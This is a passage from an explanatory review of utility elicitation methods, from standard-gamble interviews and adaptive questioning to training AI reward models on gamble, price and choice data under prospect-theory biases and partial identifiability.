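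The average loss was between 0.03 and 0.04 when the researchers built the groups from some of the women and tested the system on the others, according to a later Stanford paper. If the utilities came from gambles, a loss of 0.03 is as bad as exchanging the best outcome for a lottery with a 3% risk of death, but Chajewska and colleagues do not specify whether they used the gamble answers or the ratings.

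### Allowing for random error in an answer

The 1998 system treated the recorded utilities as exact. Chajewska and Koller instead assumed that each recorded answer is a true utility plus a random error that averages zero. They also assumed that the population consists of a few types of people, and that true utilities within each type follow a bell curve. An unusual answer could reflect an unusual preference or a mistake, and the model's estimate of the true utility allows for both.

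For a single outcome, the most likely true utility is

estimate = w × answer + (1 − w) × group average

where w is the variance of true utilities within the group divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. Suppose the group averages 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the error in one answer is 0.15, as in the Beirut retest. Then w is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0225), or 0.64. A woman who answers 0.95 gets an estimate of 0.64 × 0.95 + 0.36 × 0.70 = 0.86.

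The full model does this for all the outcomes together, so an answer about one miscarriage outcome also changes the estimates for similar ones. It also has to estimate the groups, since nobody knows in advance who belongs to which. It alternates between estimating each person's utilities from the current groups and updating the groups from those estimates, until the estimates stabilize. If someone's answers don't fit any group, the system can ask extra questions to check for a mistake.

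In simulations, where the true utilities were known, this method gave smaller errors than fitting each person's answers separately. Chajewska and Koller also fitted models with one, two and three groups to the records of the 51 women, and the three-group model fitted best. They analysed the gamble answers and the ratings separately because the two gave such different values. They cautioned that the database was too small to reveal the population's true structure.

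The model's estimate of 0.86 is an improvement if the woman gave 0.95 by mistake, but if she meant it, the estimate makes her look more like other women than she is. Like the scoring formulas fitted to surveys, the model also can't detect an error that everyone shares.

### Asking only what the decision needs

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) described a system that chooses each question based on the previous answers. It starts with a probability distribution over the patient's utilities, estimated from earlier patients, and repeats four steps.

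1. Find the plan with the highest expected utility, given what the system knows so far.
2. Estimate how much utility the patient would lose on average by following this plan instead of her own best one. If the expected loss is below a chosen threshold, stop and recommend the plan.
3. Otherwise, pick the outcome and the gamble probability for which a yes-or-no answer would improve the decision most.
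4. Ask the question and rule out all utilities that contradict the answer.

The value of a question is the expected utility of the best plan after hearing the answer, averaged over both possible answers, minus the expected utility of the best plan now.

The operation that restores full health in 85% of patients and kills the rest has an expected utility of 0.85. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to every utility from 0.60 to 1.00 for life with the illness. The average is 0.80, so the system would recommend the operation. It could first ask the patient to choose between the illness and a gamble with an 85% chance of full health. There is a 37.5% chance that the patient prefers the illness. In that case, the average utility for life with the illness rises to 0.925, and avoiding the operation gains 0.075. Asking the question therefore raises expected utility by 0.375 × 0.075, or about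 0.028.

The same question with a 65% chance of full health has no value, because even if the patient prefers the illness, its average utility rises only to 0.825 and the system still recommends the operation. Chajewska, Koller and Parr proved that, if utilities for different outcomes are independent, the most valuable question always uses a probability at which two plans are equally good, such as 0.85 in this example. The system therefore needs to compare only a limited number of questions.

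They tested the system on the records of the 51 women. They estimated the distribution from four-fifths of the records and answered the system's questions with the utilities in the remaining fifth, so no patient used the system. The ranges in the table cover mothers of different ages.

| Threshold for stopping | Average number of questions | Most questions | Average utility loss | Largest utility loss |
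|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 16 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Tighter | 5.9–9.0 | 16 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

The looser threshold gave an average loss similar to the 1998 system's, with far fewer questions. But some of the advice was bad, despite the low averages. With gamble utilities, a loss of 0.28 is as bad as exchanging the best outcome for a lottery with a 28% risk of death.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr note that people answer most reliably far from their indifference point. The system's questions should therefore be easy to answer, because they depend on where the advice changes rather than on where the patient is indifferent. On average, the first question was 0.41 away from the woman's recorded utility, the second 0.21 and the third 0.13. If the Beirut error applied separately to each answer and followed a bell curve, a patient would answer wrongly about 0.3% of the time at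 a distance of 0.41, 8% at 0.21 and 19% at 0.13.

The system treats every answer as certain, so one such mistake permanently excludes the patient's true utility. The test used answers taken from stored records, which are never inconsistent. It therefore shows how few questions are enough when people answer perfectly, but the authors mention that many people give inconsistent answers even after training.

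### Why later systems ask yes-or-no questions

A system can usually give good advice without knowing a person's full utility function. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out that some outcomes can't happen in a given situation, and that others affect the decision too little to be worth asking about. A system that needs only part of the information can also avoid asking for an exact indifference probability, which is the hardest question to answer.

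In *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, Hui and Boutilier (2008) acknowledge that an exact answer to a gamble question would be extremely informative, but they consider questions that ask for one "practically impossible to answer with confidence". They instead use bound queries, which ask for a yes-or-no choice between an outcome and a gamble, as ordinary interviews do. Each answer sets an upper or lower bound on the outcome's utility.

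Suppose a patient's utility for an illness is 0.72, and the system always asks about the middle of the remaining range.

| Chance of full health in the gamble | Patient's choice | Remaining range for the utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Illness | 0.50 to 1 |
| 75% | Gamble | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| 62.5% | Illness | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 68.75% | Illness | 0.6875 to 0.75 |

Hui and Boutilier stop asking when the range is no wider than 0.1, which here takes four questions. But a system that only has to advise on the operation can stop after two, because by then it has established that the illness is worth at most 0.75, less than the operation's 0.85.

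The questions get harder as the range narrows, but earlier mistakes do more damage. With the Beirut error, this patient would answer the 75% question wrongly about 42% of the time, but correct answers afterwards would still lead to a range just above 0.75. The patient would answer the 50% question wrongly only about 7% of the time, but all later ranges would then lie below 0.50, making the final figure at least 0.22 too low.

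Bounds can guide a decision even without a probability distribution over utilities. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, choose gamble questions that reduce the worst possible loss. After the first answer in the table, the illness's utility could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1. Recommending the operation could therefore reduce the patient's utility by up to 0.15, and advising against it could reduce it by up to 0.35, so the cautious recommendation is to operate. After the second answer, the operation can't be the worse choice, so the worst possible loss from recommending it is zero.

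Outcomes with many features need further simplification, because nobody can easily compare two gambles over 26 features. Braziunas and Boutilier (2005), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, write the utility function as a sum of terms that each cover a few features, which may overlap. Suppose that, for a laptop, one term covers screen size and weight, another covers weight and battery life, and a third covers price. A question comparing combinations of screen size and weight has to state the battery life, because battery life shares a term with weight, but it can leave out the price. Answers to a few questions about complete laptops then put all the terms on a common scale. The researchers found that, in a problem with 26 variables, they could choose yes-or-no questions by how much the answers were expected to improve the decision, and do so fast enough for live use.

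### Letting people experience the gamble

Hui and Boutilier tested bound queries on real people, asking about software features instead of illnesses. They used a version of PowerPoint that suggested ways to highlight a phrase. The 18 outcomes differed in how good the suggestions were, how many icons appeared, and how much help the user needed. Thirteen people imagined using each option before choosing, and another eight completed ten highlighting tasks with each option first. For a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome, those eight got the best outcome in seven of the ten tasks and the worst in three.

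The average utilities of the two groups differed significantly overall, although only one of the 18 outcomes differed significantly on its own. People who had tried the options generally valued the help more. Their interviews took two hours instead of 30 minutes and tired them, while some of the people who only imagined the options contradicted themselves. Two further groups practised with the software first. One group, of nine people, then only imagined the options, while the other, of eight, tried both options in the first five questions and imagined the rest. Their results were close to those of the two-hour interviews, but their interviews took only one hour.

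The developer of an AI assistant could let people try good and bad responses in the same way, which is impossible when one of the outcomes is death. Hui and Boutilier believe that utilities based on experience are more accurate, but concede that their experiment can't show this. The questions also involve little risk, because a person who gets the best version in exactly seven of ten tasks knows the overall mix in advance. The answers may therefore be closer to riskless values than to utilities for a single gamble.

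### Estimating the utility and the error together

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, allow for wrong answers instead of treating each one as a firm bound. Research they cite found that people make the same risky choice again only 75% to 85% of the time on average. Their model adds a random error to the expected utility of each option, and the person chooses the option with the higher total. This gives

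probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(EU(A) − EU(B)) / σ))

where EU is expected utility and σ is the size of the person's errors. If σ is 0.05, an advantage of 0.05 makes someone choose the better option 73% of the time, and an advantage of 0.20 makes them do so 98% of the time.

The pattern of choices can reveal both the utility and σ. Suppose a patient chooses ten times between an illness and a gamble with a 75% chance of full health, and takes the gamble six times. When the chance is 85%, the patient takes the gamble eight times out of ten.

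1. Odds of 6 to 4 mean that (0.75 − U) / σ is ln(6/4), or 0.41.
2. Odds of 8 to 2 mean that (0.85 − U) / σ is ln(8/2), or 1.39.
3. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.10 / σ = 0.98, so σ is about 0.10.
4. Substituting this into the first equation gives a utility of about 0.71.

A bound query at 75% would have misclassified this patient four times in ten. Here the patient's inconsistency is useful because it shows how close the gamble is to their indifference point.

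Chen and Liu extend this to a whole utility function for money. They look for the function and the σ that make all the observed choices most likely. They require that more money is never worse, that each extra pound adds no more utility than the last, and that the curve is never too steep. They prove that a curve made of straight segments can achieve the best fit, which makes the calculation manageable. They also prove that, under certain conditions on the choice of lotteries, the estimate approaches the true function as the amount of data grows. They tested the method on a simulated investor.

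Choices alone are not enough to separate the scale of the utilities from the size of the errors, because doubling both leaves every probability in the formula unchanged. Fixing the worst and best outcomes at 0 and 1 sets the scale, but σ is then measured relative to the gap between them, so someone who barely cares which outcome they get will look the same as someone who cares a great deal but answers carelessly. The model also assumes that people's errors don't favour either option. If people lean towards the certain option, the estimated utilities will include that tendency.

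### Learning from clicks instead of questions

*IncVNM* (Wei and Liu, 2026) learns a utility function without an interview, using the order in which someone clicks on products with uncertain outcomes, such as shares. The system assumes that users prefer each product they click to those they click later, and the last one they click to those they ignore, so each click sequence yields several choices between lotteries. It then looks for the utility function that fits these choices with the least change from its previous estimate. The function can violate some choices, but with a penalty that is larger if the previous estimate implied a clear difference between the products. New recommendations favour products with high expected utility but include some variety so that the system continues to learn.

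Wei and Liu tested it with one simulated, risk-averse user and real monthly returns for 463 American shares. In each of 580 rounds, the user saw eight shares and their returns over the previous 24 months. The researchers altered 0%, 30% or 50% of the click sequences by swapping, adding or removing a click.

The system's eight top-ranked shares were on average less than one place away from their true positions in the user's ranking when no sequences were altered, and about 2.3 places away when half were. A standard rule that weighs average return against variance, without learning from clicks, was off by about 15 places. The lists that users would see were less accurate because of the added variety. With half the sequences altered, the shares on these lists were off by almost 16 places, slightly worse than the standard rule's top-ranked shares.

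The test shows that the system can recover a utility function from ordinary choices that include some random errors, if the user has such a function and clicks according to it. A real investor might click on a familiar company without studying its returns, and the system would infer an attitude to risk from that click.

### Gamble answers as predictors of behaviour in a longer task

In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) tested whether people's gamble answers could account for their choices in a different task. The 15 participants were laboratory members who knew enough to understand the task's formal description. In the task, a person starts at the medium level and takes five actions, with the following payments.

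| Level | Stay | Try to climb | Take double pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Medium | €30 | €0 | €60 |
| High | €100 | €0 | €200 |
| Top | €500 | €0 | €1,000 |

Trying to climb succeeds one time in three. Taking double pay carries a one-in-five chance of dropping one level, except at the low level. Staying put all five times earns €150 for certain. Participants said what they would do in 33 situations, without playing the task. The situations differed in the level, the step and the money earned so far. The researchers filled in the remaining situations from the closest answers. Ten of the 15 participants changed their action depending on how much they had already earned. A utility function for total earnings can explain this, unlike the usual assumption that people maximise their expected earnings.

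The participants also answered eight standard gambles. In each, they stated what chance of winning €5,000, and otherwise nothing, would be as good as a guaranteed amount. The guaranteed amounts were €10, €30, €50, €100, €300, €500, €1,000 and €2,000. Lazzati and Metelli joined each person's answers with straight lines to get a utility function, and compared it with three generic ones. To measure how badly a function fit a person, they assumed it was the person's true utility and calculated what share of the best achievable expected utility the person's strategy would miss.

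| Utility function | Average misfit | Lowest and highest misfit |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the total | 13% | 1% and 30% |
| Participant's own gamble answers | 22% | 0% and 76% |
| Risk-neutral | 28% | 1% and 62% |
| Square of the total | 45% | 1% and 91% |

The gamble answers did somewhat better than assuming that people ignore risk, but worse than a square-root curve that was the same for everyone. Lazzati and Metelli write that the square root did better for each participant, but their figures show this for only 12 of the 15. The gamble answers fitted better for two, and one was a tie. For one of those two, using the gamble answers instead of the square root reduced the misfit from 25% to 2%. The same person accounts for more than half of the gamble answers' total advantage over the risk-neutral function, and with only 15 participants, that total advantage is small enough to be due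 to chance.

Lazzati and Metelli offer two explanations for the square root's success. A standard gamble concerns one decision, and people may be unable to apply the same utility function across a series of decisions. The square root may also happen to suit this simple task, in which case it might do worse than the gamble answers on other tasks.

The measure of misfit also favours curves that flatten out. Suppose someone takes €100 for certain when they could have €400 for certain. This is a mistake under all three generic functions, but the misfit is 50% with the square root, 75% with the risk-neutral function and 94% with the square. For all 15 participants, the square root had the lowest misfit of the three or tied for it. Part of its lead over the gamble answers could therefore come from how the researchers measured misfit.

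The gamble questions were hard to answer precisely. A risk-neutral person would value €100 the same as a 2% chance of €5,000, and €30 the same as a 0.6% chance. The utilities of modest sums therefore depend on small differences between tiny probabilities, which people tend to overweight. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a stated 2% would correspond to a utility of about 0.08 for someone who counts gains from zero. The square root gives €100 a utility of 0.14, so correcting the gamble answers for overweighting would bring them closer to the square root.

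A single task can't show which function is right. Two participants' behavior fitted all four functions almost perfectly. Lazzati and Metelli prove that choices in one task can be compatible with very different utility functions, which would lead to different choices in other tasks. They also prove that knowing a person's best strategies in every possible task would identify the function uniquely. A fairer comparison would use several tasks and check how well each person's gamble answers predict their choices in all of them.

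## Arguments and simulations about training reward models on gamble answers

The systems described so far learn a person's utilities to advise that person. The developer of a language model needs utilities to know how much each improvement matters, because one model answers questions on every subject, and training that improves some of its answers can make others worse. Gamble answers could supply this information, but the case for using them still rests on proofs and on experiments with other kinds of data.

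### What rankings leave out

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that a training method using only rankings of responses cannot always find the model its developer would like best. Their proof uses just two models and two prompts.

1. Model A gives safe medical advice where Model B gives dangerous advice. Model B words its reply to the other prompt more elegantly.
2. One developer values the medical improvement at 100 and the better wording at 0.2, and so prefers Model A. A second developer, whose users hardly ever ask medical questions, values them at 0.1 and 0.2, and so prefers Model B.
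3. Both developers rank the two replies to each prompt in the same way, so they produce identical data.
4. A method that uses only these data must pick the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the wrong model.

More comparisons would not help, because the developers would agree on those too. The problem disappears if one model is at least as good on every prompt, but real training involves trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. By the end, the model fitted 27 of the 100 worse than at the start.

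Developers can reply that their data contain more than a ranking, because people are inconsistent. The usual statistical model, called Bradley-Terry, assumes that people choose the better response more reliably when the gap in value between the two is larger, using the same formula that Chen and Liu apply to lotteries. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited comparisons would reveal the sizes of the gaps if people's errors followed this formula exactly. Perfectly consistent labellers would reveal only the order of the responses. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that standard training methods often learn the strength of preferences without being designed to.

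This works poorly for large gaps. Suppose labellers prefer the better wording, worth 0.2, 99% of the time. Under the formula, they would choose the worse response about once in ten billion comparisons if the gap were 1, and practically never if it were 100. No dataset would be large enough to distinguish those two gaps. Whitfill and Slocum make the same point with a corrected spelling mistake and corrected medical advice, since nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases. They add that most datasets contain each pair of responses only once, so nobody can observe how often people would choose each one. That is a smaller problem, because a fitted model can estimate those frequencies from similar pairs.

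### Putting a price on a better answer

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask labellers how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, labelled over 25,000 pairs of responses. They reported that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing.

To check the labels, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone, then tested both on amounts neither had seen. The first model's squared error was 56% lower, so the amounts contain information that a model can learn and that the choices do not supply. But this test can't show that the amounts measure utility correctly, because any bias in the training labels would also be in the test labels. On a small set that several labellers shared, agreement was only about 67%. The training data have one label per pair, so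 they can't show whether people would name the same amount again.

Training on amounts changed what the model learned. In 401 small tests, labellers stated their overall preference between two models that differed on three prompts. Training on amounts favoured a model the labeller liked at least as well in 90% of tests, compared with 83% for training on choices. These figures may be too favourable, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the test and expanded the one with promising results. In a full training run, the two methods favoured the better response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When each response pair was weighted by its stated value, training on amounts was ahead by 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse on differences of style, by 55.6% to 66.7%, as expected of a method that concentrates on important improvements.

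Whitfill and Slocum also prove that dollar amounts for every pair of responses would always identify the best model if utility is linear in money, meaning that an improvement worth $5 to someone is exactly five times as good as one worth $1. This assumption seems reasonable for small sums, but a rich labeller may offer more than a poor one for the same improvement. Dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation removes such differences, but also any real difference in how much people care. In Krabbe and colleagues' experiment on health states, these overall differences between people were much larger for willingness to pay than for the standard gamble.

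Whitfill and Slocum used only hypothetical payments. They cite research that found no great difference between real and hypothetical payments, but labellers have little reason to think hard about a price when both the money and the product are imaginary.

Other methods need less information from labellers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses graded labels, which record how strongly a person prefers one response, and estimates how large a gap in reward each grade represents. Its models predict the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. *GOPO* (2026) instead trains only on the ranks of learned rewards, treating their sizes as too noisy to trust. This avoids learning from meaningless gaps, but Whitfill and Slocum's two developers would again get the same model.

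### From prices to gambles

Whitfill and Slocum suggest lottery choices as another source of such labels. A gamble would avoid the assumption about money but would depend on von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which Whitfill and Slocum already assume for the developer's preferences between models. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) also notes that preferences between lotteries can reveal cardinal utilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that a full set of such preferences would determine the total reward of every possible course of events, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

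If the anchors for each gamble were the best and worst replies to the same prompt, the medical prompt and the wording prompt would both get a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference in importance would be lost. Labellers therefore have to compare outcomes across prompts. For example, a developer could offer them a choice between the better wording for certain and a chance p of the safe medical advice. If these improvements are worth 0.2 and 100, the labeller should be indifferent at p = 0.2/100, or 0.002.

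People are bad at judging such chances. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula for gains, a labeller would give a probability of only about 0.00004 the weight 0.002. They would therefore name 0.00004, which would make the medical improvement look more than 25,000 times as valuable as the wording improvement instead of 500 times. The formula may not hold for chances this small, but the calculation suggests that a developer should link very unequal improvements through several intermediate ones. This is a form of chaining, which has its own problems.

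Developers might also learn from risky decisions that people already make. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers an emergency room doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the diagnosis were always certain, every doctor would treat only the patients who were having one, so an observer could not tell whether a doctor worried more about missed heart attacks or about needless treatment.

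Uncertain cases reveal the difference. Let c be the harm of treating someone who is not having a heart attack, and 1 − c the harm of missing one. If the chance of a heart attack is q, the expected harm is (1 − q) × c from treating and q × (1 − c) from not treating. These are equal when q = c, so the doctor should treat whenever q is at least c. A doctor who starts treating at 10% considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment. The threshold works like an indifference probability, except that the observer infers it from the doctor's decisions instead of asking for it.

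Laidlaw and Russell also calculate that 74 decisions are enough for an observer to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, if the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. No number of decisions is enough if none of the cases are uncertain. The method can work with some imperfect doctors, such as one who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but otherwise decides well.

These results assume that the observer knows the probabilities and that the doctor minimises expected cost. Laidlaw and Russell leave prospect theory for future work, although it could change the answer considerably. Suppose a doctor whose true threshold is 17% weighs a 10% chance as if it were 17%. The doctor will start treating patients at 10% and will appear to consider a missed heart attack nine times as bad as needless treatment, when the real figure is about five. Choices under uncertainty reveal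 more about preferences than choices under certainty, but they also reflect how people react to uncertainty.

### A treatment with an 80% chance of success

More labels would reduce random error but not a bias that everyone shares, and such a bias can change a decision. Suppose a doctor offers a treatment to the patient whose stated utility of 0.90 for life with the illness became 0.65 after correction for loss aversion and probability weighting. The treatment has an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death, so its expected utility is 0.80. A reward model trained on the stated answer would reject the treatment because 0.80 is below 0.90, while one trained on the corrected answer would accept it. The two models would disagree about every treatment of this kind with a chance of success between 65% and 90%. For the same reason, an AI agent trained on uncorrected answers could choose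 a moderately useful response over a riskier attempt at an excellent one.

This patient would in fact refuse the treatment, so training on the stated answer may seem safer. But suppose the patient later becomes critically ill and must choose between two operations. The first offers a 50% chance of surviving with the chronic illness, and the second offers a 40% chance of surviving in full health. If either operation fails, the patient dies. This is the earlier decision with every chance of survival halved, so by the independence axiom the patient should make the same choice.

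| Decision | Model trained on 0.90 | Model trained on 0.65 | Patient who follows prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The illness for certain, or an 80% chance of full health | Illness | Full health | Illness |
| A 50% chance of the illness, or a 40% chance of full health | Illness | Full health | Full health |

With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a patient whose reference point is death gives the 50% chance a weight of 0.42 and the 40% chance a weight of 0.37. The first operation is then worth 0.27 (0.42 × 0.65) and the second 0.37. A patient whose reference point is life with the illness would also choose the second.

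Each model predicts one of the patient's two choices and gets the other wrong. No utility for the illness would predict both, because the first choice requires a value above 0.80 and the second a value below 0.80. The Murcia students showed this pattern on average, since their answers implied a higher utility when one option was certain than when both were risky. A reward model that gives each outcome one number and maximises the average can't reproduce both kinds of choice, however many labels it is trained on, so the developer has to decide which choice the system should respect.

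### Whether the patient is making a mistake

A developer who prefers 0.65 must believe, as Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker do, that the patient's refusal in the first decision was at least partly an error. One who prefers 0.90 must believe either that the patient's second decision was at least partly an error or that the patient's utilities changed between the two decisions.

One might hope that enough data would settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function, which contains what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Several combinations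 would explain the patient's refusal:

- The patient values the illness at 0.90 and maximises expected utility.
- The patient values the illness at 0.65 and follows prospect theory.
- The patient would love to die and always picks the option they like least.

The last explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual scientific preference for simpler theories doesn't rule it out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so someone who imperfectly pursues good health is about as simple to describe as someone who imperfectly avoids its opposite. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as a perfectly rational person who wants only to do exactly what they do.

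The second decision in the table rules out the first explanation on the list only if dying has the same utility in every gamble. The patient might consider it worse to die after giving up a safe option than to die when there was none. A rational patient who assigned these two deaths different utilities could make both choices. Deciding whether to allow different utilities requires a judgement about which reasons are good. Armstrong and Mindermann call such judgements normative assumptions and argue that everyone who interprets other people's behaviour relies on them.

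Their proof applies to an observer who assumes nothing, but health economists and AI developers do make assumptions. They can safely assume that most patients prefer health to death, which rules out the third explanation. The remaining question, about loss aversion, is harder to settle because people disagree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which Slovic and Tversky presented the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles that similarly tests the independence axiom. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A developer therefore can't settle the question by asking people once whether their own caution was a mistake.

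### Modelling the bias

One response is to fit the bias and the utilities together. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. The robot could go forward, slow down, stop or turn, and the researchers simulated each action 50 times per scene because pedestrians might react differently each time. They scored the results on five features, including progress towards the goal, distance from people and collisions. The true reward was a weighted sum of these features.

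Simulated users then chose between pairs of actions. Some followed expected utility, and others followed prospect theory, with either Tversky and Kahneman's estimates or stronger biases. Two learning systems estimated the weights from these choices. One assumed that users followed expected utility, while the other also estimated loss aversion and probability weighting. Tung and colleagues tested both systems on scenes outside their training data and measured regret, the difference in value between the action the user would choose and the one the system chose.

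The simpler system had lower regret for users who followed expected utility, because the second system needed more data to estimate biases those users didn't have. The second system did substantially better for users who followed prospect theory. Its regret fell steadily with more comparisons, while the simpler system's stayed higher. Tung and colleagues suggest that the simpler system fit these users' caution by distorting the reward, much as the standard gamble formula turns loss aversion into a higher utility for the illness.

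The experiment used simulated users rather than human participants, and in each case one of the systems had the right form of model for them. Real people may fit neither model, as the evidence on reference points suggests. The measure of regret also counts the simulated user's own choice as correct, even when it reflects loss aversion. A system could therefore succeed by predicting cautious choices, and the results can't show whether it should act on the corrected utilities instead.

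One standard gamble can't separate a patient's utility from their bias, so to fit the bias, the developer would also need a mix of questions, including some in which both options are risky, and enough answers from each person to allow for differences between people. If preferences shift between sessions, as some did in the kidney studies, the model has to estimate those shifts too.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend that a system model people's errors by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, instead of by listing known biases. The system would trust people's decisions more when they had thought for longer. They think this might avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since it favours explanations in which behaviour makes sense. For gamble interviews, the assumption would support Brazier and Dolan's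 advice to give respondents time to reflect, but it would help less with someone who still refuses the 80% treatment after a week's thought.

If several explanations remain, a developer could choose the action whose lowest value across them is highest. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop this approach for cases where the data fit more than one reward function. Suppose the patient has refused a treatment with a 20% risk of death, and the two candidates value life with the illness at 0.65 and 0.90. The treatment is worth 0.80 under both, while life with the illness could be worth as little as 0.65, so caution about the patient's utilities would lead the system to recommend the treatment the patient refused.

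### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Another response is to bring people's choices closer to what a learning system assumes, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to do in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid, and they knew how many points each event was worth. One common assumption is that people prefer the route that earns more points, a measure called partial return. Another is that they prefer the route with better decisions, which is measured by regret. Under this second assumption, they would choose a vehicle heading efficiently for a distant goal over one that has picked up a coin and gone the wrong way.

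They tried three methods.

- Showing participants the relevant score for each route moved choices significantly towards whichever assumption the score reflected. This isn't possible in practice, because a developer who could calculate the score would already know the reward.
- Teaching participants to calculate the score themselves also worked for both assumptions, with ten people in each group. When participants then moved to a new game, the training still worked for partial return but not for regret, which is harder to calculate. The researchers suspect that these participants were tired.
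- Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly towards partial return. A question about better decision-making had no significant effect on how well choices matched regret.

Participants trained to judge by partial return fit that assumption more closely than untrained participants did, but the reward functions learned from the trained group's choices usually led to worse behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return itself, which can leave important parts of the reward undetermined.

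They did not study attitudes to risk, but they think similar methods might work for those too. An interviewer could show people that their two choices in the table conflict and ask them to reconsider, or have them practise until they treat a 10% chance as 10%. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms would then describe the answers better, and the usual formula would need less correction.

It is hard to tell whether the training has corrected a mistake or changed an opinion. In the delivery game, the researchers had set the points themselves, so they could check whether the learned rewards led to good behaviour. There is no equivalent score to check against for life with a chronic illness. If people partly construct their preferences during the interview, the training may give a patient a preference that the developer then records as the patient's own. Fairer training would explain the arguments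 on both sides and test whether the new answers last. Correcting misunderstandings of probability is the safest place to start, because patients who misread a 10% risk would presumably want to be corrected.

### Using standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and reject elicited preferences as the general target for AI systems. They argue that preferences come from people's reasons and values and change with the context, so a number records a preference but not the reasons for it. The patient who answers 0.90 because they have young children might answer differently once the children have grown up, and a reward model trained on the number alone could not predict the change.

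Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people can always compare their options. One of their examples is a choice between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good, which violates the completeness axiom. An interviewer using ping-pong would still record an indifference probability, because the script has no way to record that the person can't compare the options. The usual defence of completeness is that people with incomplete preferences could accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that such people can protect themselves by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down.

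Continuity can fail too. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study an outcome so bad that no benefit justifies any added chance of it. A person with this preference has no indifference probability, like the patient who refuses all risk of death to cure hay fever. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a single reward can't represent this preference but a pair of numbers can. The system first minimises the chance of the unacceptable outcome and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. This describes an absolute safety rule exactly, but the system would give up any amount of usefulness for the smallest reduction in risk. Few real options carry exactly equal risks, so ordinary reward might rarely matter.

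Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards, rather than preferences, that are suited to their roles and negotiated by the people affected. A medical assistant might have to explain the 80% treatment clearly, check that the patient understands the risk and accept a refusal. It could do this without deciding whether the patient's utility is 0.65 or 0.90, and it would never overrule the patient because of a corrected utility estimate.

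But standards don't remove the need for measurement. People would have to judge the proposed standards, and their judgements could depend on wording and context, as gamble answers do. A standard such as "avoid unreasonable risks" also doesn't specify how much risk is reasonable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. A health service that must divide a fixed budget between treatments has to assign some utility to an illness, though an assistant that advises one patient may not need to.
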